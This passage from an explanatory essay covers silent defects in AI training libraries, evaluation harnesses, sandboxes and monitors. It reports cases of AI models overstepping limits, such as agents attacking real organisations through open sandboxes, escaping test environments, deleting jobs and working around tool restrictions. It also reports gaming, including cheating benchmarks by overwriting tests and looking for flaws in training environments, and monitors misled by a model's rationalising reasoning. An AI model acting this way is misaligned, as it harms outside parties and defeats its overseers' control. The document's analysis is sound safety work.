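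Anthropic suspected that flaws of this kind contributed to the July 2026 incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during evaluations. However, its later assessment could not trace the models' biased reasoning to a single cause in training.

### Defects in training libraries

Environments and graders are specific to each laboratory, but the software that runs the training is often public. A large model doesn't fit on one processor, so libraries such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM divide it among many and pass partial results between them. If a processor sends the wrong numbers, or none, the others may continue with a slightly wrong calculation.

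*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding such silent errors. The tool runs a small version of the model on a single processor, where the code is simpler and mistakes are less likely, and then runs the version that is split among many processors. Both runs start with the same numbers and data, and the tool compares their intermediate results. As in Hatton's T2 experiment, a second program serves as the test oracle.

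Splitting the work changes the order of the sums, so rounding makes even two correct programs disagree slightly. To estimate how much disagreement to expect, the tool runs the single-processor version twice, changing the input of one run by about the size of a rounding error, and measures how far the results diverge. The two defects that Jiang, Fu and colleagues examined in detail caused disagreements around 100 times the basic rounding error, which made the defects easy to tell apart from ordinary rounding.

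The tool detected all 11 known silent errors that the team collected from Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library, and found three new ones in the latest stable releases. NVIDIA confirmed the new ones.

| Type of defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 8 | The program scales its measure of error incorrectly |
| Wrong communication between processors | 4 | The processors fail to update the model's numbers |
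| Missing communication | 2 | The processors' copies of some numbers drift apart |

Developers usually look for such defects by watching the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, during training. For one of the known defects, the loss after 4,000 steps differed by only 3 per cent from that of a correct program. Those steps took 6 hours and 40 minutes, while the tool found the defect in 54 seconds. The defect was slow to show in the loss partly because it was in the model's first layer, and later layers absorbed much of its effect.

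The tool will miss any mistake that both versions share. For example, it would have missed the reversed reward in 2019 if the single-processor program had used the same reward code.

*The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 313 repairs made in 2024 to Transformers and vLLM, two popular libraries for running language models. Transformers can also train them. Of the repaired defects, 169 caused a crash and 120 gave wrong results without crashing. The true share of these silent errors is probably higher, because many may never be repaired. The counts don't measure harm, so they can't test the prediction that the most serious defects will be silent.

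Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also checked how well the libraries' own tests had worked. In Transformers, only 14 of the 230 defects had set off a test when developers introduced them. This is less bad than it sounds, because the 230 include only defects that entered the library and needed repair later, and leave out any that tests had stopped earlier.

The reasons why tests missed these defects are more informative. The researchers examined 139 of them in detail.

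| Why the tests missed the defect | Share |
|---|---|
| No test ran the faulty function | 32% |
| Tests ran the function, but not in the way that triggers the defect | 42% |
| Tests ran the faulty code, but did not recognise the wrong result | 26% |

More tests would help with the defects in the first two rows, about three-quarters of the total. The remaining quarter are further examples of the oracle problem, which running the same tests more often would not solve. Some vLLM tests, for instance, treat Transformers' output as correct, so they are unreliable when Transformers is wrong.

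*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) covers 308 fixed defects in three libraries that divide models among processors: 168 in DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and nine in Megatron-LM. Crashes were again among the most common symptoms, along with wrong results and failures to install or compile. In one case, Colossal-AI repeatedly loaded the same prompts instead of moving through the data, without raising an error. A model trained this way would still learn something, and its developers might blame the disappointing result on their method.

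Developers repaired 48 per cent of these defects by changing ten lines or fewer. A defect that takes a small repair can still have a large effect, as the single faulty line in the divorce study did. The lines to change can also be hard to find. Yu, Niu and colleagues found that almost any type of mistake could produce any of the common symptoms, so the symptom is little help in locating the cause. Some defects appear only when many processors work together, and reproducing them means paying for those processors again.

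A defect in a shared library can affect many laboratories at once. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues cite a mistake in gradient accumulation, a technique that adds up the results of several small batches of data before each model update. Several libraries implemented it incorrectly, which silently reduced the quality of models for years. Two laboratories comparing their training runs might have found no difference, because both could have been using code with the same mistake.

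## Defects in evaluation harnesses

Developers usually judge a training run by testing the finished model, so a defect in the test can hide a defect in the training. A defective test can also mislead the customers and regulators who rely on the published scores.

### Five stages and their typical defects

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 open-source evaluation harnesses in *Towards Evaluation Engineering* and divided the harnesses' work into five stages. The table gives a typical defect for each stage.

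| Stage | What the harness does | Typical defect | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Installs software and connects to the model | Two libraries need different versions of a third | Usually a crash |
| Specification | Loads the model, the test questions and the correct answers | The harness ignores a setting | Ordinary scores |
| Execution | Runs the model on each task | The harness treats a time-out as an answer | Slightly different scores |
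| Assessment | Scores each output and combines the scores | The formula measures the wrong thing | Plausible scores, often too high or too low |
| Reporting | Presents the results | The summary leaves out the number of failed runs | A single tidy number |

Set-up defects waste time but rarely produce a false score, because they stop the harness from running. The main exception is misconfigured network access, which can let a model reach real systems during a test.

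Specification defects are harder to notice. COMET, which scores machine translations, accepted a setting called sparsemax, but two of its model types ignored it and used a different mathematical function. LM Eval, a popular harness from the nonprofit EleutherAI, identified the "unknown" answers in a test of social bias by fixed positions in a list. When someone ran the test on data with a different layout, LM Eval misclassified over 8,000 answers.

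A harness can mishandle the text it passes to a model or the answers it gets back. LM Eval can run a model through either of two other programs, which differed in how they prepared text and ended answers. Llama-2-7B scored 61.5 per cent on a trivia test with one program and 7 per cent with the other.

Agents bring further problems because they need a program to carry out the model's commands and manage its memory. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 255 defects involving such programs in four agent products. Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 cases, compared with 71 crashes. In one case, the coding agent Codex shortened the record of a long session and left out the edits it had already made, so the model started planning again from the beginning. In a test, this would probably count as the model's failure.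 Tests of agents depend on similar programs, although the four products are not themselves evaluation harnesses.

A defect in assessment can be as small as one missing term. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, publishes a library with a function that scores how well a model outlines objects in an image. The function should divide the correctly marked area by the total area marked by either the model or the correct answer, but it left the area that the model had marked wrongly out of that total. If an object covers 100 pixels and a model marks those and another 100 around them, the correct score is 100 / 200, or 50 per cent, but the faulty function gives 100 / 100. A model that marked the entire image would also get a perfect score. A user discovered the defect by comparing the output with another implementation. A metamorphic test that added wrongly marked pixels and checked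 that the score fell would also have caught it.

### What issue reports can and cannot count

To find out what goes wrong most often, Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 issues posted on the harnesses' GitHub pages up to January 2026. An issue can be a defect report, a feature request or a question. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 by hand and then wrote instructions for a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to label the rest. They kept the 16,560 issues that concerned running an evaluation.

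The model chose the same stage as the researchers for 94 per cent of the sample and the same cause for 89 per cent. Agreement may be lower on issues outside the sample, because the researchers apparently used the sample to refine the instructions. Assigning causes is also partly a matter of judgement, and the two researchers initially agreed on only 78 per cent of them.

| Cause | Share of issues |
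|---|---|
| Missing feature | 24.3% |
| Missing or outdated documentation | 20.3% |
| Missing checks on inputs, outputs or the state of the program | 17.2% |
| Wrong results from faulty scoring or calculation | 8.3% |
| A change or failure in outside software or services | 7.6% |
| Settings that are wrong or have no effect | 7.0% |
| Incompatible computers or software versions | 5.2% |
| Design limits, mismatched components and misuse of memory or processors | 9.1% |
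| Other | 1.3% |

Specification accounts for 41.4 per cent of all issues, more than any other stage. This is weak evidence that loading models and data is the main source of defects, because 60 per cent of the specification issues concern missing features or documentation. A request to support a new model, for example, doesn't mean that any existing score is wrong. The remaining specification issues make up about 17 per cent of all issues. Across all stages, missing features and documentation account for nearly 45 per cent.

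In the assessment stage, by contrast, faulty scoring or calculation, which Zhao and colleagues call algorithmic error, causes 25.9 per cent of issues, and missing checks cause another 22.5 per cent. Algorithmic errors are most common in harnesses that test a single ability, such as writing correct code or resisting attacks. Their share there is 11.9 per cent in the paper's text and 16.8 per cent in a chart, but either figure is higher than for any other type of harness. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that specialised tests have fewer independent versions to compare against. If so, new safety tests are especially at risk, because their developers may have nothing to compare them with.

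Issue counts cannot measure silent errors, because someone who gets a believable wrong score has no reason to report it. The roughly 1,370 issues about wrong results include only errors that somebody noticed. Popular harnesses also attract more reports, and a typo in the instructions counts as much as a defect that reverses a ranking. The study is therefore good evidence of what frustrates users, but much weaker evidence of how many published scores are wrong.

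Zhao and colleagues also checked which harnesses could help users notice a suspicious result. Only 22.8 per cent calculate how uncertain a score is, and 8.8 per cent warn users when a score gets worse between runs. Developers of ordinary software have long used such automatic warnings, but the warnings are harder to design for AI models, whose scores can change for legitimate reasons whenever someone updates the model, the prompts or the data.

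### Time-outs scored as safe answers

Suppose a laboratory sends a model 1,000 dangerous prompts and counts the harmful answers. The model answers 700 of them, and 70 of its answers are harmful. The other 300 runs time out, and the grader marks them safe because an empty answer contains no harmful text. The harness reports a harmful rate of 70 in 1,000, or 7 per cent, but the rate among completed runs is 70 in 700, or 10 per cent.

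Even 10 per cent may be too low. A refusal takes a sentence or two, while detailed instructions for making a weapon may take several pages, so the runs that timed out could easily include a higher share of harmful answers than the runs that finished.

| Share of timed-out runs that would have been harmful | Harmful rate for all 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 22% |
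| 100% | 37% |

The reported figure is the lowest rate consistent with the data. The usual confidence interval would not reveal the problem, because it allows for chance but not for mistakes in the code. For 70 harmful answers in 1,000, the interval is about 5.4 to 8.6 per cent, which excludes 10 per cent. A warning about worsening scores might not help either. If the previous version of the model had scored 10 per cent with no time-outs, the new one would seem to have improved.

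The defect can also reverse a comparison between models. A faster model that answered all 1,000 prompts and gave 90 harmful answers would score 9 per cent and look more dangerous than the first model, even though a smaller share of its completed answers was harmful.

The simplest remedy is to record a third outcome, "no result", alongside safe and harmful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar repair to their own safety evaluation in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. The evaluation checked whether models could read disguised text, but recorded "could not measure" as "the model could not read it". They changed the code to distinguish the two.

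*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) describes a real case very close to the invented example. Erdem, an independent researcher, had four models each attack a deliberately vulnerable computer 100 times. The harness recorded almost any error from Anthropic's servers as a refusal by Claude Sonnet 4. During a capacity shortage, 91 of the 1,135 requests returned an overload error. An early draft of the paper gave Claude a refusal rate of 42 per cent. Erdem later checked the full logs, found that all 91 supposed refusals were server errors, and withdrew the figure.

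The server errors cut short 39 of Claude's runs. In the other 61, it broke into all three of the computer's vulnerable services. Its overall success rate of 61 per cent therefore understates what it could do in this test. The prompt described the attack as an authorised security test, so we can't infer from the result how Claude would treat an openly criminal request. Still, someone who read only the early draft would have thought that Claude often refused to attack, when it never refused.

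### The dispute over MMLU scores

In 2023, users of a public ranking of language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower than Meta had reported. The test was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs meant to run it: one from the researchers who created MMLU, Stanford's HELM harness, and LM Eval, which Hugging Face used for the ranking.

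| Model | Original program | HELM | LM Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LM Eval scored LLaMA-65B about 15 percentage points lower than the other two programs did, and ranked Falcon-40B first among these four models instead of third. It also gave the weakest model a higher score than the other two programs, which had put it close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

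The programs differed mainly in what they counted as an answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The original program compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and gave credit if the correct one was the most probable of the four. HELM required the model to produce the correct letter. If a model's most probable next word was "Zygote", it got no credit from HELM but could still get credit from the original program. LM Eval compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text.

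All three methods are defensible, so most of the disagreement may not have come from an ordinary defect. The mistake was to treat the three results as the same measurement. But an ordinary defect may also have contributed. *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion on the ranking's website, blamed how LM Eval split text into tokens for the LLaMA models and said a later version would raise their scores by about 5 points. Volunteers soon changed LM Eval to match the original program, and Hugging Face started rerunning the whole ranking.

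Such disputes continued even after harnesses agreed more closely. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that outside researchers often got lower MMLU scores than the models' creators. For example, Google reported 71.8 per cent for a Gemini model, while an outside group measured 65.2 per cent. Different prompts could explain the gap, but creators often published too little about their prompts for anyone to check.

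### Agents that pass by doing nothing

Tests for agents are harder to score than multiple-choice questions because the harness has to check the final state of a website, database or program. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks (sets of test tasks with their scoring rules). In seven of them, an agent could get the wrong score. Seven of the ten also had tasks that were impossible, or that an agent could pass without the ability being tested.

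One example is τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed under the rules. The agent should look up the rules and decline. The harness only checks that the booking database has stayed the same, so an agent that never responds also passes. An agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o, then a leading model, passed 35 per cent.

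| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | A useless agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | An agent can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without doing any task |
| KernelBench, programs for graphics processors | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or layout of the data | Scores 31 points too high |
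| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | The harness looks for a command in a log, not for its effect | Scores about 33 points too high |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | The grader accepts irrelevant or empty answers | Scores up to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites have changed since the test was written | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The first two rows show what a useless or dishonest agent could score, not how much any real model's score was inflated. Being able to overwrite the SWE-Lancer tests doesn't raise the score of an agent that never touches them. However, the Anthropic experiment with 80 flawed training environments suggests that some models will look for such opportunities.

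The remaining rows are more direct evidence of wrong scores. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed. In CVE-Bench, an agent was supposed to make a database pause, which can reveal the database's contents, but it passed if the pause command appeared anywhere in the log, even if the database never paused. Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench and confirmed the improvement with cybersecurity experts.

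Running an agent that does nothing is an easy way to test a harness, because its expected score is usually obvious. This also works for safety tests, where a program that returned only blank answers would have scored as perfectly safe and so exposed the time-out defect.

### METR's correction of its time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of the difficulty of tasks that AI agents can complete, called the 50 per cent time horizon. It is the time a human expert takes on tasks that a model should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a correction on 3 March 2026 for a mistake in the analysis. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

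The analysis fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The program was supposed to choose the h and β that best fitted the data, but it also penalised large values of β (a common technique called regularisation), and this made every curve a little too shallow.

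A shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks. If β is 1, its time horizon is 2 × 4, or 8 hours. If the penalty reduces β to 0.9 and the curve still passes through the same point, the horizon becomes 2 × 4^(1/0.9), or about 9 hours and 20 minutes. The model seems 17 per cent better, although it has completed no more tasks.

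The mistake tended to reduce the time horizons of weak models and increase those of strong ones, so it made progress from the weakest models to the strongest look faster than it was. It affected models in between less, so someone who checked the method on a middling model might have found little wrong.

The correction was small compared with the other uncertainties. METR's ranges often extend by a factor of two in both directions, mainly because it has only about 230 tasks, few of them very long. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model at the time, had a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public would reduce this to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. METR itself published these alternatives, most of which made recent models look less capable, and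 it kept its public record of the correction.

### Which way the errors point

Known errors in evaluation harnesses can make scores too high or too low. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, cites evidence that agents can cheat on more than 15 per cent of the tasks in popular tests of command-line work. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. A maintainer may reject working code for its style, however, so this does not mean that half the scores are wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes 4.7 per cent of the failures it examined to broken tasks, some of which sent agents to search engines that no longer worked.

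These figures can't be combined to show whether harness defects usually raise or lower scores, because researchers who inspect successful runs find undeserved successes and those who inspect failed runs find undeserved failures. Developers have more reason to inspect the failures. Suppose a harness reports that a model passed 600 of 1,000 tasks, but is wrong about 5 per cent of the passes and 5 per cent of the failures. The model really completed 600 − 30 + 20 = 590 tasks, or 59 per cent. If its developer investigates only the failures and corrects all 20 mistakes there, the score rises from 60 to 62 per cent. The selective debugging described earlier can therefore make a score less accurate even when every correction is right.

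In a safety test, a harness failure often makes the model look safer. If a run crashes, for example, the model hasn't done anything harmful. Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects in their own evaluation of whether models refuse disguised harmful requests. By their count, six made models look safer than they were, and one made attacks look more successful. The other five mostly affected different measurements or record-keeping. One of the six was a grader that counted a response as a refusal if the model merely repeated the disguised text. Another was the lack of harmless requests for comparison. When the researchers added some, one model refused 99 per cent of each kind, so its high refusal rate was not evidence that it could recognise harm.

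Zhang and colleagues think this pattern is inherent to safety testing, because a broken test will usually show no successful attacks, and such a result "does not prompt anyone to look for the bug". Twelve defects in one project are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers classified the defects themselves. But their reasoning is sound, and the time-out example and Erdem's false refusals both fit it.

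| Type of test | Effect of scoring a broken run as "no success" or "no harm" | Who has a reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Useful ability | The model looks weaker | Its developer |
| Dangerous ability | The model looks less dangerous | Outside evaluators and regulators |
| Harmful answers | The model looks safer | Outside evaluators and people the model might harm |

Some people have an incentive to find errors that inflate a model's score. Academics can publish them, as Zhu and colleagues did. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a systematic search for ways to cheat on agent benchmarks, and turns the flaws into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for anyone about to release a benchmark. METR's reputation depends on its scores, so before publishing them its staff check successful runs for cheating and look for failures that were not the model's fault. Competitors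 also gain from exposing a rival's inflated score, if they can run the same test.

These incentives work best for public benchmarks. A laboratory's internal test for harmful answers may have few readers outside the team that runs it. The developer has a commercial reason to accept a measured rate of 7 per cent and release the model on time. A member of the safety team who suspects that the real rate is 10 per cent has to ask for a delay. The people whom the model might harm have the most to gain from a correction, but they probably don't know the test exists.

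## Defects in sandboxes, monitors and other safety tools

A broken sandbox or monitor often shows no sign of failure, because even a working one rarely has anything to stop. A faulty evaluation harness, by comparison, still produces a score that somebody can question.

### Why a quiet safeguard proves little

Suppose a company runs 50,000 agent tasks a year, and a model attempts something dangerous in one task in 100,000. A perfect monitor would raise no alarm in about 61 per cent of years, while a dead monitor would never raise one. If the company initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that its monitor was dead, a year without alarms should increase that to 8 per cent, though most people would probably become more confident in the monitor.

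Real monitors also raise false alarms. These at least show that the monitor is running, but when real danger is rare, they can overwhelm the people who review them. The blogger zihaoliu, in *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, cites monitors from METR that caught 80 to 90 per cent of the runs in which a model cheated and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. If 10 runs in 10,000 involve cheating, such a monitor flags eight or nine of them along with about 500 honest runs, so a reviewer reads around 60 reports for each real case. This may help explain why reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments.

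The direct way to test a safeguard is to cause the event it should stop, for instance by telling a model to try to escape from a sandbox. But testers can test only for dangers they have thought of, and a later settings change can disable a safeguard that passed every test.

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting intended only for internal use disabled these classifiers on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Over eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges there. The setting turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers flagged, so no reviewer could see that anything was missing.

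Anthropic later had a newer model search the old transcripts for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately looked for weaknesses. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The exercises could have exposed the fault much earlier, because they included more than 370 transcripts that working classifiers should often have flagged, and a weekly count of warnings would have been zero. Anthropic concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely, and raised its February estimate of the risk from very low to low.

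A monitor that works perfectly can still miss activity it doesn't cover. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a case where Anthropic neither logged nor monitored one employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents through the deletion. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but Anthropic has no monitoring record to check this.

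### Four incidents in one partner's environments

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. In a typical exercise, the model has to find secret information on another machine in a simulated network. Anthropic turns off some of the model's usual safeguards because they would hide what it can do. Safety therefore depends heavily on the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during these evaluations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

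The same outside partner, Irregular, had built all the environments. Every prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection until July. Irregular had also given one fictional target a name that matched a real website. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack.

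This was an ordinary silent error. It occurred where one organisation's software connected to another's, and defects were expected to be concentrated there, based on the comparison with scientific software. Each company may have assumed that the other had checked the connection.

The accounts contain no sign that researchers' self-image was responsible. Irregular specialises in security testing, and a professional engineer could have left the same connection open. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that blocking internet access was a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

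Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. That spring, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this work did not cover evaluations, especially outside ones. Its February risk assessment had also omitted the contractor platforms. In both cases, the failure happened in a system people had left out, despite their hard work on the systems they had listed.

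The prompt could have been a second layer of protection, but its wording depended on the sandbox being closed. The statement "You do not have internet access" became false once the sandbox was open, and it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still have applied with the connection open. Anthropic now asks its partners to use that kind of wording.

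Offline monitors, which read transcripts after the event, had limited coverage. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors read every transcript in one category of internal traffic but only 0.2 per cent of those in the category that included these incidents. If a monitor picks whole runs at that rate, it has a 1.4 per cent chance of picking at least one of the seven runs. If it picks individual requests, it has an 86 per cent chance of reading at least one from a run of 1,000 requests, but a single request may look harmless.

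The open connection would have been much easier to find than the unauthorised access it allowed. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to unauthorised access, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing a case. But the connection was presumably open whenever a misconfigured environment ran, so a single attempt to load an outside web page from inside the sandbox would have revealed it.

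### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident in detail. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had identified three incidents. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

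Anthropic found the defect late, and because of news from outside. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". Nobody can know what Anthropic would have found eventually, but the dates support the criticism. Casar's office counted a delay of about three months from an incident in April, and the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, dated from January.

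The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed a related problem much faster. It had deliberately given agents internet access for an exercise that began on 25 July, and some acted outside the exercise's scope. OpenAI (2026), whose model was among those involved, reports that AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour. AISI knew the connection was open and so had more reason to watch it, but the case still shows the value of monitoring network traffic as well as what a model writes.

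Anthropic first searched the runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, it had used an AI agent to find those runs, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

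Finding the four known incidents again is a useful test of the wider search, but four cases are too few to show that it rarely misses one. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Its designers also knew what those four looked like. The wider search does correct the main weakness of the first search, which could not find incidents in transcripts it did not open.

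In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases that the company considers significantly less severe. In some, Claude worked around restrictions on data or on a tool for fetching web pages.

### Open sandboxes and broken ones

The Claude models in the four incidents did not have to break out of anything. A misconfigured sandbox can leave access open, and a simple test can reveal the problem. A sandbox can also have every setting right and still contain an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did in July. Finding such a flaw requires trying to break the sandbox, or having a model try, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that a more capable model would fail too.

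The two kinds of failure overlap, since an unknown flaw is also a defect in the sandbox's code, but they call for different tests. Misconfiguration seems to have been the more common kind at Anthropic. When Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations run in its own sandboxes, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources it should not have reached. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system.

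### The models' conduct as a separate failure

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than a failure of alignment, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers want. It had relied largely on the models' chains of thought, where they often called the internet a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had been wrong to make such strong claims on that basis. It now also faulted the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

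The evidence for this came partly from restarting models at points in the recorded runs and changing what they saw. Clearer signs that the outside systems were real did not meaningfully change how Claude Mythos 5 acted until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

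In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models always said first that they thought the environment was simulated, which it was, so the 30 per cent may not be a good guide to what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the sandboxes had been closed. The link from software defect to harm is fairly clear, because the models could not have reached the outside systems without a connection or a successful escape. But the defect alone was not sufficient, since a more careful model could have noticed the open connection and stopped, as one of the four eventually did. Closing the connection also does not fix the models' faults, which will still be there the next time a sandbox is open.

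### Layers that fail together

If two layers of protection each fail 1 per cent of the time when someone needs them, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. Common-cause failures make this much too optimistic. Reliability engineers use a simple formula to allow for them:

P = (1 − b)²p² + bp

Here P is the chance that both layers fail, p is each layer's chance of failing, and b is the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause. The first term is the chance that the layers fail for separate reasons, and the second is the chance that one cause disables both. With p = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 it would be if the layers failed independently.

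| Shared fraction b (illustrative values) | Chance that both layers fail | Compared with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | Same |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 50 times |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 100 times |

When b is 0.1, the shared cause accounts for over 90 per cent of joint failures. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would reduce the total only from about 0.0011 to 0.0010, while halving b would nearly halve the total. A company may therefore gain more by making two layers less alike than by adding another of the same kind.

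Shared code raises b because one faulty library or setting can disable everything that uses it. One setting, for example, turned off both Anthropic's classifiers and their records. Shared staff raise b because people carry their assumptions from one job to the next. An engineer who is sure that a sandbox has no internet connection will see little reason to make the monitor watch for one. Shared habits and deadlines raise b too. If a team tests its safeguards only when it first installs them, all of them can decay unnoticed, and a team on a tight deadline may shorten the checks on every layer at once.

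A shared supplier can spread the same weakness to several companies. Semafor reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests by Irregular. Irregular attributed all three companies' incidents to the same problem in its test environment, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Because the three competing laboratories all depended on one company's settings, they were not independent checks on the safety of such tests. The shared supplier also helped spread the warning, as Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular.

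Layers can also share a weakness when one AI model monitors another. Anthropic tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably caught this kind of behaviour |
| Classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Classifiers for autonomous work in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
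| New offline monitors that read the chain of thought | Would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The same biased reasoning had led the model to carry on. A program that only recorded connections to outside addresses would not have been affected by that reasoning. The other results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran these tests, and the next incident may look different.

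### Libraries for safety research

Researchers who study safeguards rely on shared libraries too, and a defect in one can produce the same wrong conclusion in several laboratories. The essay by zihaoliu argues that a defect in safety research tends to appear as a failure of safety "without an explicit signal". Suppose a researcher tests a method that should stop a model from learning to cheat, but a defect sets every reward to zero. The model never learns to cheat because cheating earns no reward, so the method seems to work. Training a second model without the method would expose the defect, because that model would not learn to cheat either.

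Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, has similar problems. To find out whether a neuron (one of the model's units) causes deceptive answers, a researcher can set its output to zero and see whether the deception stops. If the library counts layers from 0 and the researcher counts from 1, the program zeroes a neuron in the wrong layer. The deception continues, and the researcher wrongly rules out the neuron that caused it.

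A researcher could load the model through the library, change nothing and compare its answers with those of the original. This would catch a mistake in how the library copies the model, but not the mistake in counting layers. To catch that, the researcher could silence a neuron whose effect is already known and see whether the expected change appears.

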